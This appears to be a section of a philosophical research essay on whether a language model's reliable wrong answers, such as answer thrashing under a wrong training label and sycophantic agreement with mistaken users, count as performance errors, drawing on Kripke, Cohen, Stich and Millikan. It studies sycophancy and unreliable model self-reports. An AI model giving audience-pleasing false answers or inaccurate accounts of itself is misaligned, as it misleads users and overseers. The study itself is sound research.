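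In interviews before Opus 4.6's release, Anthropic also asked the model about thrashing. One instance described it as something external to the model's reasoning overriding its own computation. That instance may have been interpreting Anthropic's account rather than independently confirming it, because Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed. The word "external" is also doubtful, because the tendency to say 48 and the ability to calculate 24 belong to the same network, and training produced both.

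Changes in the model's emotion representations are evidence that doesn't depend on its choice of words. Anthropic averaged the activations over 40 examples of thrashing in Mythos Preview. The representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and fell when it recovered. This suggests that the model's state changes as soon as the error appears. But the average came only from cases that Anthropic had already identified as thrashing. Anthropic also warns in the Opus 4.8 card that such representations respond to the surface meaning of the text, so an angry complaint could account for part of the pattern.

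A model's claim to have misspoken is also weaker evidence when real accidents are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's words are accidents, and when asked, it disowns 90% of those and 10% of the words it meant. Out of 1,000 words, it would disown 9 of the 10 accidents and 99 of the 990 intended words, so only one in twelve disowned words would be an accident. A disowned word is much more likely to be an accident if it contradicts a calculation the model has just written, but in those cases a reader can see the error without asking the model.

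Newer models often say that their reports about themselves are unreliable. Opus 4.8 raised this doubt in 95% of Anthropic's automated interviews about its circumstances. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its reports against its internal states. Claude Opus 5's most frequent concern was the integrity of its own reports, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. These statements are also self-reports, and training may have shaped them as much as it shaped the claims they qualify. They therefore don't show how often a model is wrong about whether it misspoke.

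Comparing reports with behaviour is more informative. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, did this with two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's summary, the model's reports of which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but they only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. A model can thus describe itself consistently even when the description is a poor guide to its behaviour. An equivalent test for claims of misspeaking would be to train a model on many problems with deliberately wrong labels, then compare how often it claims to have misspoken after giving a trained wrong answer and after giving an answer it reached by its own reasoning.

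## When a reliable divergence stops counting as a performance error

A model that calculates 24 and then answers 48 does what training rewarded but contradicts its own calculation. Whether the answer is a performance error depends on whether we judge it by what training rewarded or by the calculation. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with people who make the same mistake every time. Some consider how often the error occurs, others how it came about or whether the speaker would take it back.

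### How often the error occurs

The simplest proposal is that a speaker is set to produce whatever they reliably produce. The best argument for it is that behaviour is the main evidence anyone has about the rules another person follows. Corder relied on this evidence when he worked out learners' provisional grammars from the wrong forms they repeated.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem for a close relative of this proposal, the theory that what people mean by a symbol depends on how they are disposed to use it. On this theory, someone means addition by "+" if they are disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke objected that people can be disposed to make systematic mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19.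 Most people would say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. On the theory, however, Smith means addition without carrying and 28 is the right answer, because no reliable behaviour can be an error if reliable behaviour sets the standard.

Defenders of the theory reply that only dispositions under ideal conditions count. A tired person who answers 28 might answer 38 after a night's sleep. But Smith forgets to carry even when he is rested. To exclude his errors, defenders would have to stipulate that under ideal conditions he carries out his intention to add, and the theory was meant to explain what makes it true that he has that intention. Kripke therefore thought the reply was circular.

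Describing the ideal conditions in purely physical terms doesn't help much either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the theory also has to cover numbers too large for anyone to add, and adding them would take extra brain matter and a much longer life. Nobody knows what a person altered in this way would answer, and the changes might drive them insane.

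The philosopher Jared Warren (2020) tried to describe suitable conditions without mentioning meaning or intention. *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) lists Warren's three requirements: nothing interferes with the person's thinking, the person gives the same answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations, and the share of other answers approaches zero as the attempts increase. By this standard, someone who normally carries but forgets to at the 17th step of a long sum has made a mistake.

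Warren's account works well for occasional slips, but Berg argues that it fails for reliable errors. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches might call both "elms", even when rested and sober. On Warren's account, this person means "elm or beech" by "elm" and makes no mistake. Yet the person may insist that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. If the person mixed up the two words unpredictably, they would have no stable disposition, and on Warren's account they would mean nothing by either word. Berg finds both results implausible. Warren also concedes that some errors may remain under his conditions, and Berg asks what would make them errors if the answers given under those conditions set the standard.

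Kripke's argument leads to the much more radical conclusion that no fact about a person settles what they mean. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that a reliable answer can be wrong by the speaker's own standard. If Smith counts out two heaps of 19 marbles, gets 38 and gives up his answer of 28, that is ordinary evidence that he meant to add. (Kripke's sceptic would reply that Smith may mean something odd by "count" too, but that reply would undermine every claim about error, including claims about rare errors.) But the example doesn't show that Smith's mistake is a performance error. He may never have learned to carry, in which case he is correctly following a faulty procedure.

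A circle like Kripke's appears when researchers correct a model. Villuri and colleagues repaired most of Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES answers with a new threshold, but they chose that threshold because it made answers correct, so the repaired answers aren't independent evidence that the model was set to answer correctly. No single threshold was ideal for every wording of the question, either. A threshold fitted to one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% on wordings whose offset differed by two standard deviations.

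### Errors that nearly everyone makes

Linguists accept that some performance errors are almost universal. Stich, in *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, gives the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." It probably obeys the rules of English, and it means that the things one could buy in Germany for the price of what he wanted were amazing. But most people firmly judge it ungrammatical, because short-term memory handles nested clauses badly. Their judgment is a performance error even though they make it reliably and in the same direction.

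The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen extended this reasoning to logic and probability in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). Psychologists had found reasoning errors in most of the people they tested. On one version of the four-card task, only 5 of 128 university students got the right answer. In a December 1980 questionnaire, 68% of 93 people ranked Ronald Reagan as more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. Cohen argued that no such result could show that people's underlying competence was irrational.

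Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out Cohen's argument that a theory of how people should reason has to start from their intuitive judgments about particular inferences. The theorist looks for the simplest principles that fit most of those judgments and treats the exceptions as noise. A psychologist describing people's reasoning competence uses the same judgments in the same way, and so reaches the same principles. Cohen concluded that people's competence must match the correct standard, and that their errors come from inattention, memory limits and the like.

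Stich's main objection is that people may differ in their reasoning competence, as French and Korean speakers differ in their linguistic competence. Cohen's method would then produce several theories of correct reasoning. If each person's own theory is right for them, someone with a foolish rule reasons correctly by following it. If the majority's theory is right for everyone, any fallacy becomes correct once most people's competence includes it. Stich thinks people instead defer to experts in reasoning, by whose standards most other people can turn out to reason badly.

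Psychologists also doubted that these errors were all passing lapses. Stanovich and West found that people who made errors on one task tended to make them on others, which counted against this idea, although the correlations had other possible explanations. According to Hitcock, Stanovich describes the belief that human beings are necessarily rational as "Panglossian", after the Voltaire character who thinks that everything is for the best.

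The frequency proposal lets reliable behaviour set the standard, which makes a reliable performance error impossible. Cohen's argument has the opposite fault, because it makes a systematic error of competence close to impossible. He wrote that a different competence would simply produce evidence for revising the standard. No result could count against his argument, so it can't be used to decide whether a real error is one of competence or performance.

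Research with probes carries a similar risk. If researchers train a probe on correct labels and treat the probe's answers as the model's competence, that competence will tend to look correct, and the model's wrong answers will look like failures to express it. The difference is that a probe can fail, as Villuri and colleagues' probe did on the longer ant paths.

### What selection favoured

Warren defined normal conditions as those in which human thinking evolved, without referring to correct answers. Oxygen affects how people think, for example, but it doesn't count as interference, because people evolved breathing it. The equivalent for a language model would be the conditions of its training. If training regularly rewarded agreement with mistaken users, agreeing with them would be normal behaviour.

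The philosophers of biology Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), developed a theory of function that leads to the same conclusion. They held that a trait's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. So a heart malfunctions if it can't pump, but not if it is quiet. A trait's function doesn't depend on how often the trait performs it. Fertilising an egg is the function of sperm, even though very few sperm ever do it.

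Reinforcement learning resembles selection in the relevant way because it strengthens whatever led to rewarded outputs. If an agreeable but false answer persists because people rewarded it, then on this account it does what it was selected for, and the model that gives it is working properly.

Stich describes an animal example of something that works properly by producing falsehoods. Rats that fall ill after eating food with a distinctive taste avoid that taste afterwards, even when an experimenter made them ill with radiation as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats don't come from food with a distinctive taste, in which case most of these aversions rest on a false connection. Evolution could still favour them. Suppose food causes one illness in five, avoiding a harmless food does a rat 1 unit of harm, and eating a poisonous one again does 50. Avoiding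 the suspected food then does 0.8 units of harm per illness on average, while continuing to eat it does 10, so avoidance is much the better rule even though it is wrong 80% of the time.

It is hard to say exactly what selection favoured. Stich also describes a toad that can learn in a single trial to avoid a foul-tasting millipede but will go on swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. Philosophers disagree about cases like this. Neander argued that a frog's visual system picks out small, dark, moving things. On that view, the system makes no error when it responds to a pellet. Millikan judges error by how the rest of the animal uses the signal. The signal helped frogs survive only when it led them to food, so on her view a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error.

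The same disagreement arises over sycophancy. Training may have selected for agreeing with the user, for giving answers that raters like, or for giving accurate answers that raters also happened to like. A model that agrees with a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia fulfils the first function and perhaps the second, but not the third. The preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, so they support more than one account of what training selected for.

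Slips of habit are a problem for the theory even when the description is clear. When Mehserle drew his gun instead of his taser, the routine worked as practice had shaped it, but Amaya still counts this as a slip. A defender of the theory could answer that practice had favoured this movement for occasions when he meant to use the gun, and this time he did not. The test would then be whether selection favoured the output in situations of the same kind.

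This version of the test separates the two kinds of answer thrashing. The model probably wrote the wrong variable name by misapplying a habit that training had reinforced on other programs. In the triangle problem, training rewarded 48 for that exact question because the label was wrong, so 48 was not a malfunction.

But training had also selected the ability to solve equations, which gave 24. The theory can assign a function to both this ability and the tendency to say 48, but it doesn't determine which one should have controlled the answer.

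### The reward, the developer and the model's reasoning

Another possible standard is the developer's aim, and people often judge machines by what their makers intended. If a factory sets every thermostat five degrees too high, all of them are defective, even though each one reliably does what its settings make it do. Sycophancy is also an error by this standard. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o because the model did not behave as the company wanted.

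However, the error is then in the training. In Reason's terms, the developers made a mistake rather than a slip. The model is more like a pupil whose teacher taught her the wrong formula. If she applies it correctly and gets a wrong answer, she hasn't slipped, and telling her to be more careful won't help.

The history of rewards can't settle the matter either. Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she says she loves a present, and she learns to say it about every present. As long as she says it to please people, it is a polite lie. As an adult she decides to be honest with her sister, but when she opens a hideous jumper from her, she says "I love it" out of habit. The words and the rewards behind them are the same as before, and she may do it every birthday, but it is now a slip because she was trying to say something else.

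Norman and Reason both define a slip by comparing an action with the agent's own intention, so the model's own reasoning is the most relevant of these standards. On the triangle problem, the written calculation gives at least some evidence of what the model would otherwise have answered. A sycophantic answer often comes without written reasoning, so researchers have to look at how the model treats the answer to find out whether it departs from any standard of the model's own.

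### Taking the answer back

Reasoning experiments give some support to Corder's idea that slips can be identified by whether people can correct them. Dawes (2000) writes in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* that people are poor at producing logical conclusions but impressively good at recognising which conclusions are rational. He suggests that they often work from an incomplete version of the problem. If so, they can know what counts as a right answer and still fail to reach it.

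Some errors, however, persist after correction. In the version of the card task with 128 students, each card had a left and a right half, one of which was covered. Participants had to say which hidden halves they needed to see to check whether a circle on the left always came with a circle on the right. Many named only the card with a visible circle on the left. The experimenters then also uncovered the left half of a card with no circle on the right, and it had a circle. Stich reports that many of these participants agreed that this card broke the rule but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first one. A passing lapse does not explain this well, because the participants kept defending their answer after seeing the counterexample.

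The test can go wrong in both directions. Some people with aphasia don't notice their own speech errors, so a speaker can make a slip and never correct it. A speaker can also take back a correct answer, as Claude 1.3 readily did when a user expressed doubt. Asking "Are you sure?" is a useless check on a sycophantic model, because its retraction may be another case of agreeing with the user.

A better check is to put the claim to the model in a new conversation, without indicating what anyone thinks of it. If the model rejects the claim there after accepting it from a user, it didn't accept it out of ignorance. Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison between a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and what it told a customer. They found that training the model to satisfy users weakened the link between the two.

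A liar would also give the right answer in a neutral conversation, so this check can't distinguish a slip from a lie. It only shows that the speaker had the right answer available.

### Following the audience

Lies and flattery, unlike slips, change with what the audience wants. Suppose users ask 100 questions whose right answer is A, and half of the questions come from users who favour B and half from users who favour C. A model with a fixed lean toward B will give B to both groups, while a sycophantic model will give B to the first group and C to the second. If the sycophantic model answers A when the question is neutral, its wrong answers depend on the user, much as a flatterer's do.

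The strongest reason for not treating sycophancy as a slip is that a sycophantic model adjusts its words to suit the listener. A person who says "darn bore" for "barn door" isn't doing that, and the speakers who leaked secrets even did so against their own interests.

But slips can also depend on the audience. The female experimenter in Motley and Baars's study probably brought sexual words to mind, but the men who slipped were not saying what she wanted to hear. A user's opinion could affect a model in the same way, because it puts the wrong answer into the prompt.

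Researchers could test whether a model is echoing the user's answer or trying to please the user by having the user mention an answer without favouring it, as in "I was sure it wasn't B." The model should choose B more often than usual if it is echoing, and less often if it is trying to please. Existing evidence partly supports the second explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found extra deference toward users who seemed closed to disagreement, which echoing alone would not produce.

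A reliable divergence stops looking like a performance error, even if the model has the right answer available, once the output changes in ways that keep its effect on different listeners the same. The failure of some other process is then no longer a good explanation for the output. An output can follow the audience's wishes without anything like a conscious plan to deceive, just as a thermostat keeps a room at a certain temperature without a plan.

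### Building on the answer

What a speaker says next may also reveal which answer they accept. When Norman said "reputation" for "representation", his next thoughts were still about representation. Someone who tells a lie has to keep later statements consistent with it, and someone who sincerely believes a falsehood will draw conclusions from it without noticing. We would therefore expect speakers to build on a lie or a false belief in their later reasoning, but not on a slip.

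This test is weaker for language models, because they reason partly from their own text. If a model samples a wrong number by chance partway through a maths solution, that number can determine everything that follows. People also copy a digit wrongly and carry on with the sum, but a speaker can usually remember what they meant to say.

The test is more useful when a model's reasoning does not build on an answer it has given. In the triangle transcript, the wrong answer, 48, appeared many times, but the model kept recalculating the right one, 24. That is good evidence that 48 had not replaced 24 in the model's working, even though the model finally submitted 48.

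To test for this in sycophancy, researchers could ask follow-up questions that depend on the disputed fact without naming it. After a model has agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they could ask which city the federal parliament meets in. If the model answers "Canberra", that would suggest the agreement had little effect beyond the one sentence. "Sydney" would be harder to interpret, because the model could have changed its verdict or could just be staying consistent with what it told the user. The sycophancy studies described earlier mainly measured whether models gave in, not what they concluded afterwards.

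### When the verdict may not be a belief

All these tests assume that the model has a verdict of its own for the output to contradict. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to be well informed.
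- Coherence: its values fit together. If it gives "Canberra is the capital" a probability of 0.9, it should give the denial about 0.1.
- Uniformity: the same representation works across different subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on medicine.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

The standard of use makes it hard to count a reliable divergence as a performance error. On this view, if a model's internal verdict never affected what it said, the verdict wouldn't be a belief, and there would be no evidence that the model's answers diverged from one. The activations would contain information about the right answer, much as a tree's rings contain information about its age, but a wrong answer wouldn't be a slip or a lie.

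One can reply that beliefs guide actions as well as speech. A man who always tells his family that he feels fine, but secretly books an appointment with a heart specialist, believes that something is wrong. A model might likewise tell a customer that a television has an OLED screen, but leave that television out when filling an order for OLED sets. If a verdict guided a model's choices or tool use, it could meet the standard of use even if the model always contradicted it in conversation.

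The verdict often has some effect on what the model says, too. In Qwen3-0.6B, it raised and lowered the margin between YES and NO, but never enough to change the answer. When Pandey silenced the heads that carried an error signal in Gemma-2-2B, sycophantic agreement rose sharply, so the signal had been limiting it. The evidence on uniformity is weaker, since the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* often failed on questions unlike those they were trained on. A verdict can meet these standards to different degrees, and it is probably better to say how far it meets each one than to decide whether it is a belief.

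Some philosophers would object to attributing beliefs to such a divided system. Stich discusses Daniel Dennett's view that to describe something as having beliefs is to treat it as fully rational. Dennett thought that when people's statements contradict the evidence or each other, there is no stable way to say what they believe. Stich replies that people can easily describe what the students in the card experiments did, which was to understand the problem, hold a wrong view about it and defend that view vigorously. He suggests that people attribute beliefs to others by assuming others are like themselves, so an error is easy to describe if one can imagine making it. On that view, sycophancy is easy to describe in terms of belief, because most people have agreed with something they thought was false. Answering YES 1,200 times in a row while being able to tell which half of the answers are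 wrong is harder to describe that way, because it is much harder to imagine doing.

### When the words may mean something else

An apparent divergence can also disappear if the speaker uses a word in an unusual sense. Berg describes someone who thinks "cow" means horse. If this person sees horses and calls them "cows", the statement is false in ordinary English but matches what the person believes. If the person sees cows and calls them "cows" when they meant to call them horses with some other word, the statement is true by accident. Finding a divergence requires knowing both what the speaker thinks and what the speaker's words mean.

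Malapropisms raise this problem in everyday speech. In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs", and the audience understands that she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Donald Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), distinguished how a listener is prepared beforehand to interpret a speaker, the "prior theory", from how the listener interprets a particular utterance, the "passing theory". Communication succeeds if speaker and listener end up with the same passing theory, so for that moment "epitaphs" means epithets, even though its dictionary meaning is different.

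In *A Gricean Theory of Malaprops* (2017), Elmar Unnsteinsson argued that malapropisms are a special kind of mispronunciation. On his account, Mrs Malaprop says what she means to say but mispronounces one word in a way that happens to sound like another. This still treats her as having made an error, which is harder to express on Davidson's account. But on both accounts she hasn't said anything about inscriptions on graves, so what she says doesn't contradict what she thinks.

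The reversed labels in the experiments by Villuri and colleagues could be such a case, since a listener who learned to swap "A" and "B" would understand the model nearly perfectly. But this near-perfect reversal occurred with only one order of the two options, so it may not reflect a stable private meaning. If the model instead attached its verdict to the wrong letter at the last step, its answer would resemble a slip.

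In another test, the researchers negated the question, so that YES meant a conclusion did not follow. Qwen3-0.6B still mostly answered YES, and its accuracy fell to 38%. It answered NO 40 times, and 32 of those answers were wrong because the conclusion was invalid and the correct answer was YES. But an English speaker may answer "No" to "So it doesn't follow?" and mean that it doesn't. The model may have used NO in that way, or it may have ignored the negation.

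Giving YES a different meaning can't explain why the model always answers YES to the original question. Listeners can learn that "A" means B and "B" means A, but they can't recover two different verdicts from an answer that never changes.

Reinterpretation also has limits for sycophancy. If every user came to read "You're absolutely right" as an empty courtesy, like "Dear" in a letter to a stranger, a model that wrote it would not be claiming that the user was right. But a user who asks for the capital of Australia wants to know, and is likely to take "Sydney" as an answer.

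### The cases compared

The table applies these criteria to six of the cases. "Reward" means that training or practice rewarded this output in situations of this kind. The answer thrashing entries refer to the triangle problem. "No evidence" marks a question the research described so far does not answer.

| Case | Happens nearly every time | Reward | Speaker disowns it when checking | Follows what the audience wants | Later reasoning builds on it |
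|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonerism | No | No | Usually | No | Grammar may adjust to it; no evidence on reasoning |
| Habitual misnaming | No evidence: surveys didn't count correct uses | None known | Probably, but no measurements | No evidence | No evidence |
| Sampling error in a model | No | No | No evidence | No | It can, as in the maths example |
| Constant YES in Qwen3-0.6B | Yes, on the original question | Not needed: it was there before preference training | No evidence | No evidence: the tests included no user opinions | No evidence: the answers were single words |
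| Answer thrashing | Repeatedly in one transcript; no evidence across attempts | Yes, through a wrong label | Yes, in its written reasoning | No evidence | No: it kept returning to 24 |
| Sycophancy | In some models and conditions; rare in others | In part | Sometimes, when asked in a neutral way | Yes, though some of this may be repetition of the prompt | No evidence |
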